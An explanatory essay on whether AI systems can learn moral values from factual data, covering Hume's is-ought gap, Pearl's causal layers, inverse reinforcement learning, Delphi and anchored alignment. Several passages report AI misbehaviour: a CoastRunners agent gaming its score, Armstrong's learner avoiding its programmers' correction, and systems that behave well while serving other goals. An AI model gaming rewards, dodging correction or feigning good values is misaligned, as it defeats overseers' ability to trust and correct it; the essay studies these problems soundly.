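# Learning Moral Values from Factual Data, and the Problem of Counterfactual Reasoning

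## The question and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to have systems learn standards of conduct from what people do, choose, say and write, rather than from written rules. Part of the appeal is that a system can satisfy a written goal literally while missing its purpose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent ran up a high score by looping in circles and never finished the race. One alternative to writing goals down is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goal (the "reward function") that would explain it.

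Two objections apply to all such methods. Many philosophers hold that no set of facts about people settles how anyone ought to act. Critics also point out that moral reasoning often depends on what would have happened, or what people would want, in circumstances that never arose and so left no record.

### The woman and the wallets

Suppose a woman has found twelve lost wallets, in shops and on station platforms, and has handed in every one with the money still inside. Each time, other people could see her. A system that learns from the records of these cases can predict with some confidence what she will do if she finds another wallet on a busy platform.

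The records give it much less evidence on other questions. They contain nothing about what she would do on an empty platform or why she hands the wallets in. She may care about the owners, fear the police or enjoy a reputation for honesty, and any of these motives would produce the same twelve entries. The records also contain nothing about whether she ought to hand wallets in. Most people will think the answer is obvious, but they did not get it from the records.

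More data would help with some questions more than others. A researcher could leave a wallet on an empty platform, hide a camera and see what the woman does. Her motive is harder to establish, because she might return the wallet out of concern for the owner or because she suspects a hidden camera. And it is hard to see what footage would show that she ought to return it.

Gaps like the empty platform are common. Gabriel notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people face in real life. This leaves out rare situations such as emergencies, where a wrong guess could matter a great deal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a more everyday example. Its author values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

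### What "her values" could mean

The word "values" is itself ambiguous. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that it can refer to what people see as desirable, which observation can establish, or to ethical principles, which on their account observation alone cannot. Gabriel divides the ground more finely, and the wallet case needs the finer division, because someone who asks about the woman's values may be asking any of three things:

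- What does she in fact care about or approve of? These are her **actual values**. If she cares only about her reputation, then that is the answer.
- What would she value if she were better informed and reasoned well?
- What is in fact worth valuing, whatever she or anyone else thinks?

People use the phrase **ideal values** for the answers to both of the last two questions, which makes the answers easy to confuse even though they can differ. Suppose the woman hands wallets in only because she believes the station's cameras record everything. If she learns that the cameras are dummies, she may start keeping the money. Her conduct would then be worse even though her preferences were better informed. Gabriel makes the general point by drawing on the philosopher David Hume, who held that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including harm to oneself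 or others. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant reply that reason also determines which goals are worth having. If they are right, a fully rational woman would value what is worth valuing, and the two questions would have the same answer, but Gabriel judges this richer idea of rationality both contested and indeterminate.

People's actual values can also differ from their informed ones without any wrongdoing. People choose things that hurt them because they are addicted or do not know the effects of their choices. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A system that treated their choices as their considered wishes would continue to give them little.

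Whichever of these a system is meant to learn, knowing a value is different from being guided by it. A program could perfectly predict what the woman, her neighbours and a panel of ethicists would say about a lost wallet, and use the predictions to keep the money and escape blame. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares such a system to a human sociopath, on whom ethics lectures have no effect. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have names for the same distinction. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call it a "knowledge-action gap" in *Knowing But Not Doing*, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "knowing-doing gap". The dispute about learning values from facts is mostly about knowing them, but a system that learned everything about human values would still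 need some reason to act on them.

### What counts as factual data

Factual data are records of what happened, including what people said and judged as well as behaviour such as purchases and clicks. If we counted only behaviour, the idea of learning values from factual data would be too easy to criticise. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, list preferences, survey results, large-scale analyses of behaviour and "linguistic expressions of value" among the things a machine might imitate. For moral judgments, Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, assembled 1,618 real dilemmas, each with the distribution of people's verdicts and the reasons they wrote down.

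A record of a moral judgment is a record of a fact. "Many people find deception to be unethical" describes people, as Kim and his co-authors observe in the 2018 paper, whereas "Lying is unethical" is itself a moral judgment. Records of what people say about cases that never arose are also records of facts. If the woman tells an interviewer that she would have handed the wallet in even on an empty platform, the interviewer has a record of her saying so, which is some evidence, though perhaps poor, of what she would have done. The objection about facts must therefore be that even a complete record of human moral opinions and arguments would leave something out.

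Its classic source is a remark by Hume in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality begin with statements about what *is* and then move without notice to statements about what *ought* to be, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading took him to mean that no moral conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. It does not follow from "few people return wallets" that keeping them is acceptable, and on this reading "nearly everyone condemns keeping them" does not establish that keeping them is wrong. Other scholars find a narrower claim. On one such reading, people cannot first discover right and wrong without feelings of approval and disapproval, but someone who already has moral concepts can draw particular moral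 conclusions from facts. This reading leaves more room for learning from data, though it is unclear whether a machine that has only records of other people's feelings meets the condition.

### Counterfactuals and Pearl's three layers

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have been the case had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a different claim and, as far as anyone knows, false. Philosophers also apply the term to sentences whose "if" clause may be true. A doctor who says "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" may be arguing that Jones did take it.

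Such claims depend on unstated conditions. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end. Similarly, "Had the platform been empty" doesn't specify why it was empty, such as because it was three in the morning, or whether the woman knew that it was empty.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three layers by the kind of information needed to answer them. The everyday examples below are from *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019).

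| Layer | Everyday question | Question about the wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Associational: what goes with what | Are shoppers who buy toothpaste more likely to buy floss? | When other people can see her, how often does she hand a wallet in? |
| Interventional: what happens if someone acts | If I take an aspirin, will my headache go? | If a researcher arranges for her to find a wallet while alone, will she hand it in? |
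| Counterfactual: what would have happened in this very case | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | On Tuesday she handed one in before a crowd. Would she have done so had the platform been empty? |

Pearl's notation distinguishes the three kinds of claim. An associational claim has the form $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that somebody has observed $x$. An interventional claim has the form $P(y \mid do(x))$, where *do* means that somebody has brought $x$ about. A counterfactual claim has the form $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred had $x$ occurred, given that $x'$ and $y'$ in fact occurred. This last expression refers to two incompatible courses of events, the real Tuesday and the imagined one, so an experiment cannot settle it directly. A researcher can put the woman on an empty platform next week but cannot rerun Tuesday. Similarly,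 Pearl points out that nobody can give patients a drug and then observe how those same patients would have fared without it.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and associational ones. The reverse does not hold. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that data from one layer almost never settle questions about a higher one. Pearl directly connects counterfactuals, the top layer, with ethics, calling them "the building blocks of scientific thinking, as well as of legal and moral reasoning". In his example, civil courts test for responsibility by asking whether the injury would probably not have happened but for what the defendant did.

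### Models, and what data can settle

To compute answers at the upper layers, Pearl and his colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest. Each equation states how its variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors, to which the model assigns probabilities. For the wallets, one equation might make "hands it in" depend on whether anyone is watching and on the woman's character. To answer the question about Tuesday, an analyst would keep her character and the other background factors as Tuesday's events suggest they were, change "watched" to "unwatched", and work through the equations again. The model makes explicit which facts stay fixed, which the sentence about the empty platform leaves open.

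The difficulty is getting the right equations. Suppose that in one model the woman hands wallets in whether or not anyone is watching, and in another she does so only when someone is. Both models fit all twelve records perfectly but give opposite answers about the empty platform. Records of another thousand wallets from crowded platforms would not show which model is right, because both predict those too. A quantity is **underdetermined** when models that fit the data equally well disagree about it, and **identified** when the available data, together with stated assumptions, fix it to a single value.

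With suitable assumptions, ordinary records can be enough to identify a causal effect. In Pearl's example, a patient's gender affects both the chance of taking a drug and the chance of recovering. If gender is the only thing that affects both, and recovery does not influence who takes the drug, the records are enough to identify the drug's effect. The analyst works out the recovery rate for men and women separately, with and without the drug, and averages the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. But the data in this example can neither support nor refute the assumption about gender, so the answer should be trusted only as much as the assumption. For some questions, no such method exists. Pearl calls these "non-identifiable", and the program he describes should stop and report failure when given one.

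### Three views and five disagreements

One view is that values can be learned from facts about people. A participant in the comments under the forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* argued that human moral psychology is part of the natural world, and that a sufficiently good model of it would do what we now ask moral philosophy to do. A second view, which Kim, Donaldson and Hooker defend, is that facts must be joined to a moral principle, because observation can show whether a principle's conditions hold in a given case but cannot supply the principle. A third view is that moral reasoning needs counterfactuals that data do not contain, so a model may match every record and still be wrong about cases that never arose. Another commenter under the same post raised this objection to the first commenter's argument. Someone can consistently hold both the second and third views.

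The three part company on five questions.

1. **Does behaviour reveal the values behind it?** Several motives explain the twelve wallets equally well, and Gabriel warns that choosing between such explanations may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are.
2. **Can counterfactuals be inferred from data?** The argument is over how far experiments and stated assumptions can make up for what the records lack, and where the assumptions are to come from.
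3. **Does avoiding harm require counterfactuals about individuals?** If harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a careful system seems to need answers of the kind that nobody can get about Tuesday. A training goal that uses only actions and their outcomes might serve as well.
4. **How well do language models reason about counterfactual and moral cases?** They learn from text in which people discuss both all the time, so their performance bears on how much such text can teach.
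5. **Can data show what people would value if better informed?** Nobody has records of the woman as she would be if she knew everything relevant, and someone has to decide what counts as relevant before anyone can predict what she would want.

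## The view that values can be learned from facts about people

The case for learning values from facts starts with the point that the woman with the wallets has her values, whatever they are, because of how her brain works, which is a matter of fact. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes an essay on this point by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued that because a brain is finite, some finite description would cover every judgment its owner would make, but that this description would be very long. His example is a wish to get your mother out of a building. A genie that only increased her distance from the building could throw her out of it, and one that brought her out badly burned would also have missed something you wanted. Each correction to the wish has to add another thing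 people value.

Defenders of the view don't expect anyone to write human values down. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that philosophers cannot even agree on how to restate "happiness" in other abstract terms, let alone in computer code. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs either, but programs learn to do it from examples. MIRI's 2017 research agenda proposed that programs learn human intentions in the same way.

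Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the boldest version of the idea, in which a system learns an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) from human behaviour and then maximises it. A program that only imitates people can at best match them, but one that had learned their goals could achieve those goals better than they would. To find out whether the idea works even in principle, Shah assumes unlimited data and computing power. Researchers may put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. They could therefore simulate the empty platform and observe her behaviour there.

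A commenter on Shah's post replied that someone with different memories may be a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories intact. But he conceded that if life experiences change who someone is, the search for her one true utility function will probably fail.

None of this conflicts with Hume. The aim is to build a machine that does what people value, and what they value is a fact about them whether or not they are right to value it.

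### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has to allow for people's mistakes. Researchers usually assume that a person picks better options more often than worse ones, without always picking the best. The standard formula makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a',s)}}$$

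Here $V(a,s)$ is how good action $a$ is in situation $s$ by the person's own standards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. When there are only two options, the probability that she chooses either one depends, for a given $\beta$, only on the difference in value between them.

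The woman with the wallets may act as she does because she is honest or because she is afraid of the police. If she is honest, returning a wallet is worth 2.2 units more to her than keeping it, whether or not anyone is watching. If she is afraid of the police, returning it is worth 2.2 units more when someone is watching and 1.4 units less when nobody is. With $\beta = 1$, the formula turns these values into probabilities.

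| Explanation | Chance of a return when watched | Chance of a return when unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fear | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely and then sees her return five wallets on a busy platform. By Bayes' rule, each return multiplies the odds on honesty by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay even no matter how many returns the observer sees. The observer's estimate of the probability that she would return a wallet on an empty platform is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55.

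Then a hidden camera records her returning one wallet on an empty platform. This multiplies the odds on honesty by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the probability of honesty to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. The estimated probability that she would return the next wallet on an empty platform rises to 0.77. Had she kept the wallet, the probability of honesty would have fallen to about 0.11. Someone who can run experiments can therefore learn from one well-chosen observation what any number of badly chosen ones would not show.

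But the calculation also depended on choices that didn't come from the observations, because the observer picked the two explanations, gave them even odds and set $\beta$. A third explanation, that the woman always suspects a hidden camera, would give 0.9 in both columns, so no number of returns could distinguish it from honesty. The choice of $\beta$ also matters, because a return that suggests a firm preference in a careful person may be a fluke in an erratic one. Shah says in the comments under his post that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone does not supply such a model.

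### Learning from recorded judgments

People also say what they think is right, so a system can learn from their moral judgments instead of inferring their values from their conduct. Children's stories are one source of these judgments. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name shows whether the behaviour is good or bad. The researchers took 1,387 sentences, replaced the names with pronouns, and used half of the sentences to train several programs to tell good behaviour from bad.

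On the other half, the best program, a version of the language model BERT, agreed with the strip 90.8% of the time. BERT without training on the strip agreed 61.4% of the time, and twenty human volunteers agreed 81.8% of the time. The trained program probably beat the volunteers because it had learned how this particular strip separates good behaviour from bad, which they had to guess, and not because it understood good behaviour better. The researchers had also made some choices before any learning began. They used only strips from 1995 onwards because manners had changed since 1940. Before testing the programs on plot ideas from a 1928 handbook for writers, they removed the openly racist and misogynistic ones.

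The best-known attempt to learn from recorded judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) compared the approach to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

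Delphi's data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, consisted of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) traced many of the situations to Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers supplied the judgments. Most of these workers were educated, white and American, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the Delphi paper.

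The researchers started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already had extra training in common-sense questions. They thought this background necessary because a system cannot judge whether to let a child poke a coin into a socket unless it has some information about electricity. They then trained it on the Norm Bank. Talat and colleagues set out the usual objective for such training, which is to make this quantity as small as possible:

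$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ describes a situation and $j_n$ is the judgment that somebody gave of it. The sum depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the judgments people actually gave, and it is large when those probabilities are low. Delphi is therefore a very pure case of learning values from factual data.

Delphi worked better than many people would have guessed. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On judgments held back from training, it matched the workers 92.8% of the time. In the journal version, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues took the gap as evidence that systems need explicit moral teaching, but two of their other results make that conclusion doubtful.

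A few dozen examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score to 82.8%, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data. Much of the gap may therefore have come from how the workers phrased and sorted their answers, and the models may have already learned the moral content from ordinary text. OpenAI has long since replaced both models in the comparison.

Delphi's failures appeared within days. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from the website, which soon added a disclaimer and then terms to accept. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running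 a red light because one is in a hurry. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

Jiang and colleagues tested for prejudice more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these sentences overall, and about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The Norm Bank and the text behind it evidently contained information about both how the world treats poor people and how people think it should treat them, and adding "should" moved the model's answers from the first towards the second. But the researchers needed a standard from outside the data to count the rejections as errors, which they took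 from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, however accurate the model becomes. They argue that such a model at best reproduces the opinions of one population at one time, whereas ethics develops through argument and dissent from accepted opinion. They also deny that Delphi merely describes what people think, since answering "it's wrong" amounts to telling the user what not to do. The journal version more carefully presents Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of American participants, without endorsing those judgments. That answers the objection only if users also see the output as a prediction, but Delphi's website printed "it's wrong" rather than "most of our workers would call this wrong," which is a statement about the workers.

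Other researchers have since used Delphi to steer game-playing programs away from harmful actions and to make chatbots safer. Jiang and colleagues collected new judgments on questions that Delphi had got wrong, and the resulting model, Delphi+, rejected 0.7% of the human-rights sentences instead of 1.3%. They also stopped relying on recorded judgments alone and built a hybrid that splits a case, such as shooting a bear to save your child, into its parts. The hybrid gathers Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, adds verdicts from ten general moral rules such as "do not kill", and selects the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Russo's 2025 collection of dilemmas addresses another weakness, Delphi's single answer to each case, by keeping the whole spread of people's verdicts.

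### How people learn morality

Some philosophers argue that values can be learned from data because people learn much of their own morality this way. Peter Railton, in *Moral Learning* (2017), argues that moral intuitions can come from the same general capacities that let people learn from experience which foods are safe or whom to trust. If so, an intuition may reflect a good deal of evidence, even when the person who has it cannot say what that evidence was.

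In *Rational Rules* (2021), Shaun Nichols argues that ordinary statistical reasoning can explain how people learn particular moral rules. Suppose a child hears adults scold people for dropping litter, but never for walking past someone else's litter. The rule might be narrow (don't drop litter) or broad (don't let litter lie around). Say the narrow rule forbids four kinds of conduct, and the broad rule forbids those plus four others. If the scoldings are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each one has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. After five scoldings, all for dropping litter, the evidence favours the narrow rule by $2^5$, or 32 to 1.

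This matters for the argument about missing cases, because the child has learned something about walking past litter from the fact that nobody mentioned it. But her inference depends on how the examples reached her. If adults only scold people when they catch them in the act, she can infer much less from their silence about everything else. A child would also learn a cruel rule just as efficiently through the same reasoning if the adults around her enforced one.

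### Can a system learn what to value for its own sake?

Petersen raises a puzzle about whether any system, human or machine, can learn its deepest values. He begins with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It learned to value its queen only as a means to winning, and it will give the queen up whenever that wins the game. It did not learn its final value, winning, which it pursues for its own sake.

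Petersen argues that a system cannot learn its real final value. Learning differs from random change because a learner corrects errors, and an error is a distance from some standard. If a system corrects a supposedly final value, it must be measuring that value against a further standard. That standard is then the real final value, and the system has not learned it. Petersen traces this argument back to Aristotle and Hume.

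Bostrom answers that a system can have a fixed goal without knowing what that goal is. Suppose he writes some values on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds a machine whose goal is to realise whatever the paper describes. The goal never changes, but the machine can learn a lot about it by studying Bostrom and guessing what he would have written. It would also have reason to be careful in the meantime, since Bostrom probably didn't recommend harming people. The goal "do what humans would find most rewarding" has the same structure, and Petersen treats inverse reinforcement learning as a way of pursuing it.

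Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives this kind of learner a mathematical form. It has a set of candidate utility functions $u$, and $C(u)$ stands for the claim that $u$ is the correct one. Given evidence $e$, the learner picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

where $w$ ranges over the ways the world might be. In words, it scores each possible world by every candidate, weights the scores by how likely each candidate is to be correct in that world, and averages over worlds.

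Armstrong shows that such a learner can have a motive not to learn. In his deliberately silly example, a machine is undecided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, with a probability of 0.5 on each. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also first ask its programmers which value is right, and it already knows that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It therefore doesn't ask, because by staying undecided it can cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3, or 1.5.

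The trouble is that the correct value depends on whether the machine puts the question. Armstrong's remedy begins with the condition that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct:

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid a)\big) = P(C(u))$$

He then shows that this must also hold conditional on any fact, since otherwise the machine can still gain by avoiding certain mixtures of factual and moral information. A machine that meets the full condition and knows that its programmers would say "cake" must already value cake. Bostrom's envelope has this feature because its contents stay the same whether or not anyone looks. With living programmers, the machine has to be guided by what they would say if it asked, which is a counterfactual.

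Petersen accepts that Bostrom's machine learns values in an important sense, and thinks people do something similar. Ebenezer Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to replace the goal of hoarding money with that of spreading cheer. He could also be said to have wanted happiness all along and found out what it consisted of. But this leaves the problem of how to give a machine a goal that is vague enough that it must learn what the goal involves, yet specific enough that it learns the right thing.

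Petersen proposes building in many simple values and letting the machine work out what they have in common. If the machine is rewarded only for seeing smiles, it may fill the world with pictures of smiling faces. If it is also rewarded for laughter, people's reports that they are happy, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion, and the programmers set rules for how these trade off, then tricks that earn one reward will tend not to earn the others. The machine might eventually hypothesize that one thing, happiness, lies behind most of the signals, and start to investigate it. Petersen calls such machines "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended goal".

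The proposal makes the puzzle less troubling without removing it. Petersen says that overall coherence among the machine's beliefs and goals would be its one fixed and unlearnable aim. The result also depends on how different considerations are weighted. His example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between keeping his post at Columbia University and taking a new job at Harvard. Petersen makes up scores for the two: Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen admits that finding the right weights will be hard, and that with a superintelligent machine there may be no chance to correct the first mistake.

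### Have language models shown that the problem was overestimated?

These discussions assumed that getting human values into a usable form would take special methods. Then general-purpose language models began to give sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett argued in October 2023 that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. He distinguished between a system that understands human values but might lie about them or keep silent, and one that openly tells people which outcomes are good. He thought GPT-4 could do the latter about as well as an ordinary person, so developers could soon ask a later model about outcomes and use its answers as a working "human value function".

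Barnett reports that MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted an advanced system would understand human values, but worried about whether it would care about them. He agrees that they always thought caring was the harder part, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares. But he points to places where they had treated specification as hard too. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI described the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. According to Soares, the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. A system that follows the intended instruction is evidence that this difficulty was smaller than it looked. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

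How useful this approach is depends on how good the value function has to be. Barnett thinks it should match the judgment of an average person, and that requiring much more is unreasonable. His critics answer that a powerful system would search a vast range of possible outcomes for the one with the highest score, and that this search is likely to find any errors in the function. A model can do well on the cases people usually ask about and still be unreliable on strange ones. Tests of language models on counterfactual cases provide some evidence of how serious that risk is.

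In Barnett's favour, the target Yudkowsky set in his essay about the genie was an ordinary person's judgments, not better ones.

The point about caring still holds even if Barnett is right about specification. A system with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions, and the same faults in its reasoning will probably hurt it elsewhere, so training that rewards accuracy tends to correct them. But a system with the wrong goals can still predict people, or the economy, perfectly well. Optimists reply that developers choose what training rewards, and can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise wrong answers. However, a system that behaves well because it has good values would receive the same reward as one that behaves well because doing so currently serves some other purpose. The developers are like the observer on the busy platform, who can watch any number of wallets being returned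 and still think honesty and fear equally likely as the motive.

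## The view that facts must be joined to a moral principle

A developer who has taught a machine what people value must still decide whether the machine should act on those values. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that facts alone cannot settle that question. They distinguish "values" in the sense of what people prefer from "values" in the sense of defensible ethical principles, and argue that a record of people's preferences does not show which principles are defensible.

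The simplest version of Hume's claim, that a valid argument can never have factual premises and a moral conclusion, turns out to be false. As Singer notes in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015), the logician Arthur Prior refuted it in 1960. From "few people tell the truth" it follows by ordinary logic that either few people tell the truth or deception is ethical. A moral claim has appeared in the conclusion, but the premise gives nobody a reason to believe it. Singer therefore limits the claim to conclusions that are "relevantly normative". In their 2018 paper Kim and colleagues express a similar restriction as a formula:

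$$(N_c \wedge G_c) \rightarrow N_p$$

If the conclusion is normative ($N_c$) and rests only on the premises ($G_c$), then at least one premise must also be normative ($N_p$), because a valid argument can only draw out what its premises already contain.

The same paper divides machines into two kinds. A **mimetic** system imitates human activity that bears on values. Designers of an **anchored** system tie its behaviour to things worth valuing in themselves, such as honesty or health. A machine built to be as honest as the average person would be mimetic. One built to be honest in every case, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is, would be anchored. Kim and colleagues call an anchored system "hybrid" if it also learns from observation.

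Their standard example of a mimetic system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from other users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned by observing pedestrians did better. It learned to keep to the right because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians. Kim and colleagues remark in their 2019 paper that the same method on a crowded New York street might have produced a "demon wheelchair".

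### "Machines ought to have our values"

Supporters of value learning can add the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. If we value honesty, it then follows that machines ought to value honesty. Kim and colleagues accept that this argument is valid but dispute the added premise. Most people cheat a little, they say, so a machine that copied us would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they see in others. In the 2021 paper, they add that the original problem returns "at a deeper level", since someone can ask which facts show that machines ought to imitate us.

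The point about cheating is weaker than it looks, because many people who cheat also think that cheating is wrong. A system that learned from people's judgments, as Delphi did, could learn to rate cheating as bad even if the people were cheaters. But sometimes the judgments themselves are wrong. In 1838 legislators in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, and a machine trained on an accurate record of their opinions would have learned the same view.

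Developers could leave such opinions out of the training data, but Kim and colleagues point out that the machine would then be learning its trainers' principles, which the trainers ought to state and defend. They make a similar point about the Moral Machine, a website that has collected millions of opinions on whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Its designers did not ask about race. If some respondents value the lives of a racial minority less, the results omit that view, and the designers made an ethical choice by excluding it.

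Gabriel reaches the same difficulty by considering how a machine might learn from people. If it learns from a moral expert, somebody has to choose the expert. If it learns from millions of people, somebody has to decide whether to include sociopaths and fundamentalists. Engineers could also simulate many agents and keep the most moral ones, but they would need a standard for ranking them. He concludes that inference from human data cannot solve the problem by itself, because the people who produced the data could be mistaken. Because people disagree so widely about morality, he would have developers look for a fair way of choosing principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than anchor the system to one moral theory.

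A more technical way around the problem is to assume that each person has a utility function and to use data only to estimate it. Researchers do this when they design "assistance games", in which a machine tries to help someone while learning that person's utility function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". A utility function puts liberty, equality and mercy on a single scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that no such scale exists. If he was right, engineers who assume one have made a moral commitment and presented it as a modelling choice. They could instead have the machine keep the values separate and discard an option only when another is better by every value. But several options will usually remain, and picking one in effect weighs the values against each other.

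That is a fair objection to utility functions, but another of Spizzirri's arguments treats two separate problems as one. He observes that someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding. He argues that more data on behaviour cannot distinguish these, because what people choose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct. But whether someone misunderstood the options is a question of fact, even if data on behaviour alone may not answer it. We could know exactly why the woman returns wallets and still not have answered the moral question.

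### Values that evolution may have distorted

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider whether human values would deserve to be copied even if a machine learned them perfectly. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In their version, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

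Evolutionary debunking arguments treat moral beliefs in the same way. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true. Some philosophers use this reasoning against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of ranking our species above others. Joyce, Sharon Street and others apply it to morality as a whole.

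If any of these arguments works, a perfect learner would copy the distortion along with everything else. Dale and Saad consider imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning and find that neither solves the problem on its own. A machine could learn the right response to debunking arguments from people who respond to them well, but experts disagree about what the right response is, and there is no large, uncontroversial set of examples. A machine that had learned our values might also change its values after encountering such an argument.

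Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", and some critics think the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. The size of the error also matters, because our values might be so far off that copying them would be a catastrophe, or slightly off in ways we could live with.

The same worry applies to anchored systems. If evolution has undermined all our moral judgments, it has also undermined our judgment about which principle to build in. Some of the narrower arguments target the kind of ethics that Kim and his co-authors favour. Joshua Greene, for example, argues that evolutionary considerations count more against deontological values, which concern duties and constraints, than against values that concern consequences. Kim and his co-authors could answer that they derive their principles from the logic of reasons for action rather than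 from moral intuitions. That answer depends on the derivation being sound, and they sketch it in the 2021 paper but do not try to defend it in full.

### How a principle and data can work together

Kim and colleagues still want machines to consider what people think and do. In their hybrid method, designers use a moral principle to work out what would have to be true for an action to be ethical, then use data to find out whether it is true.

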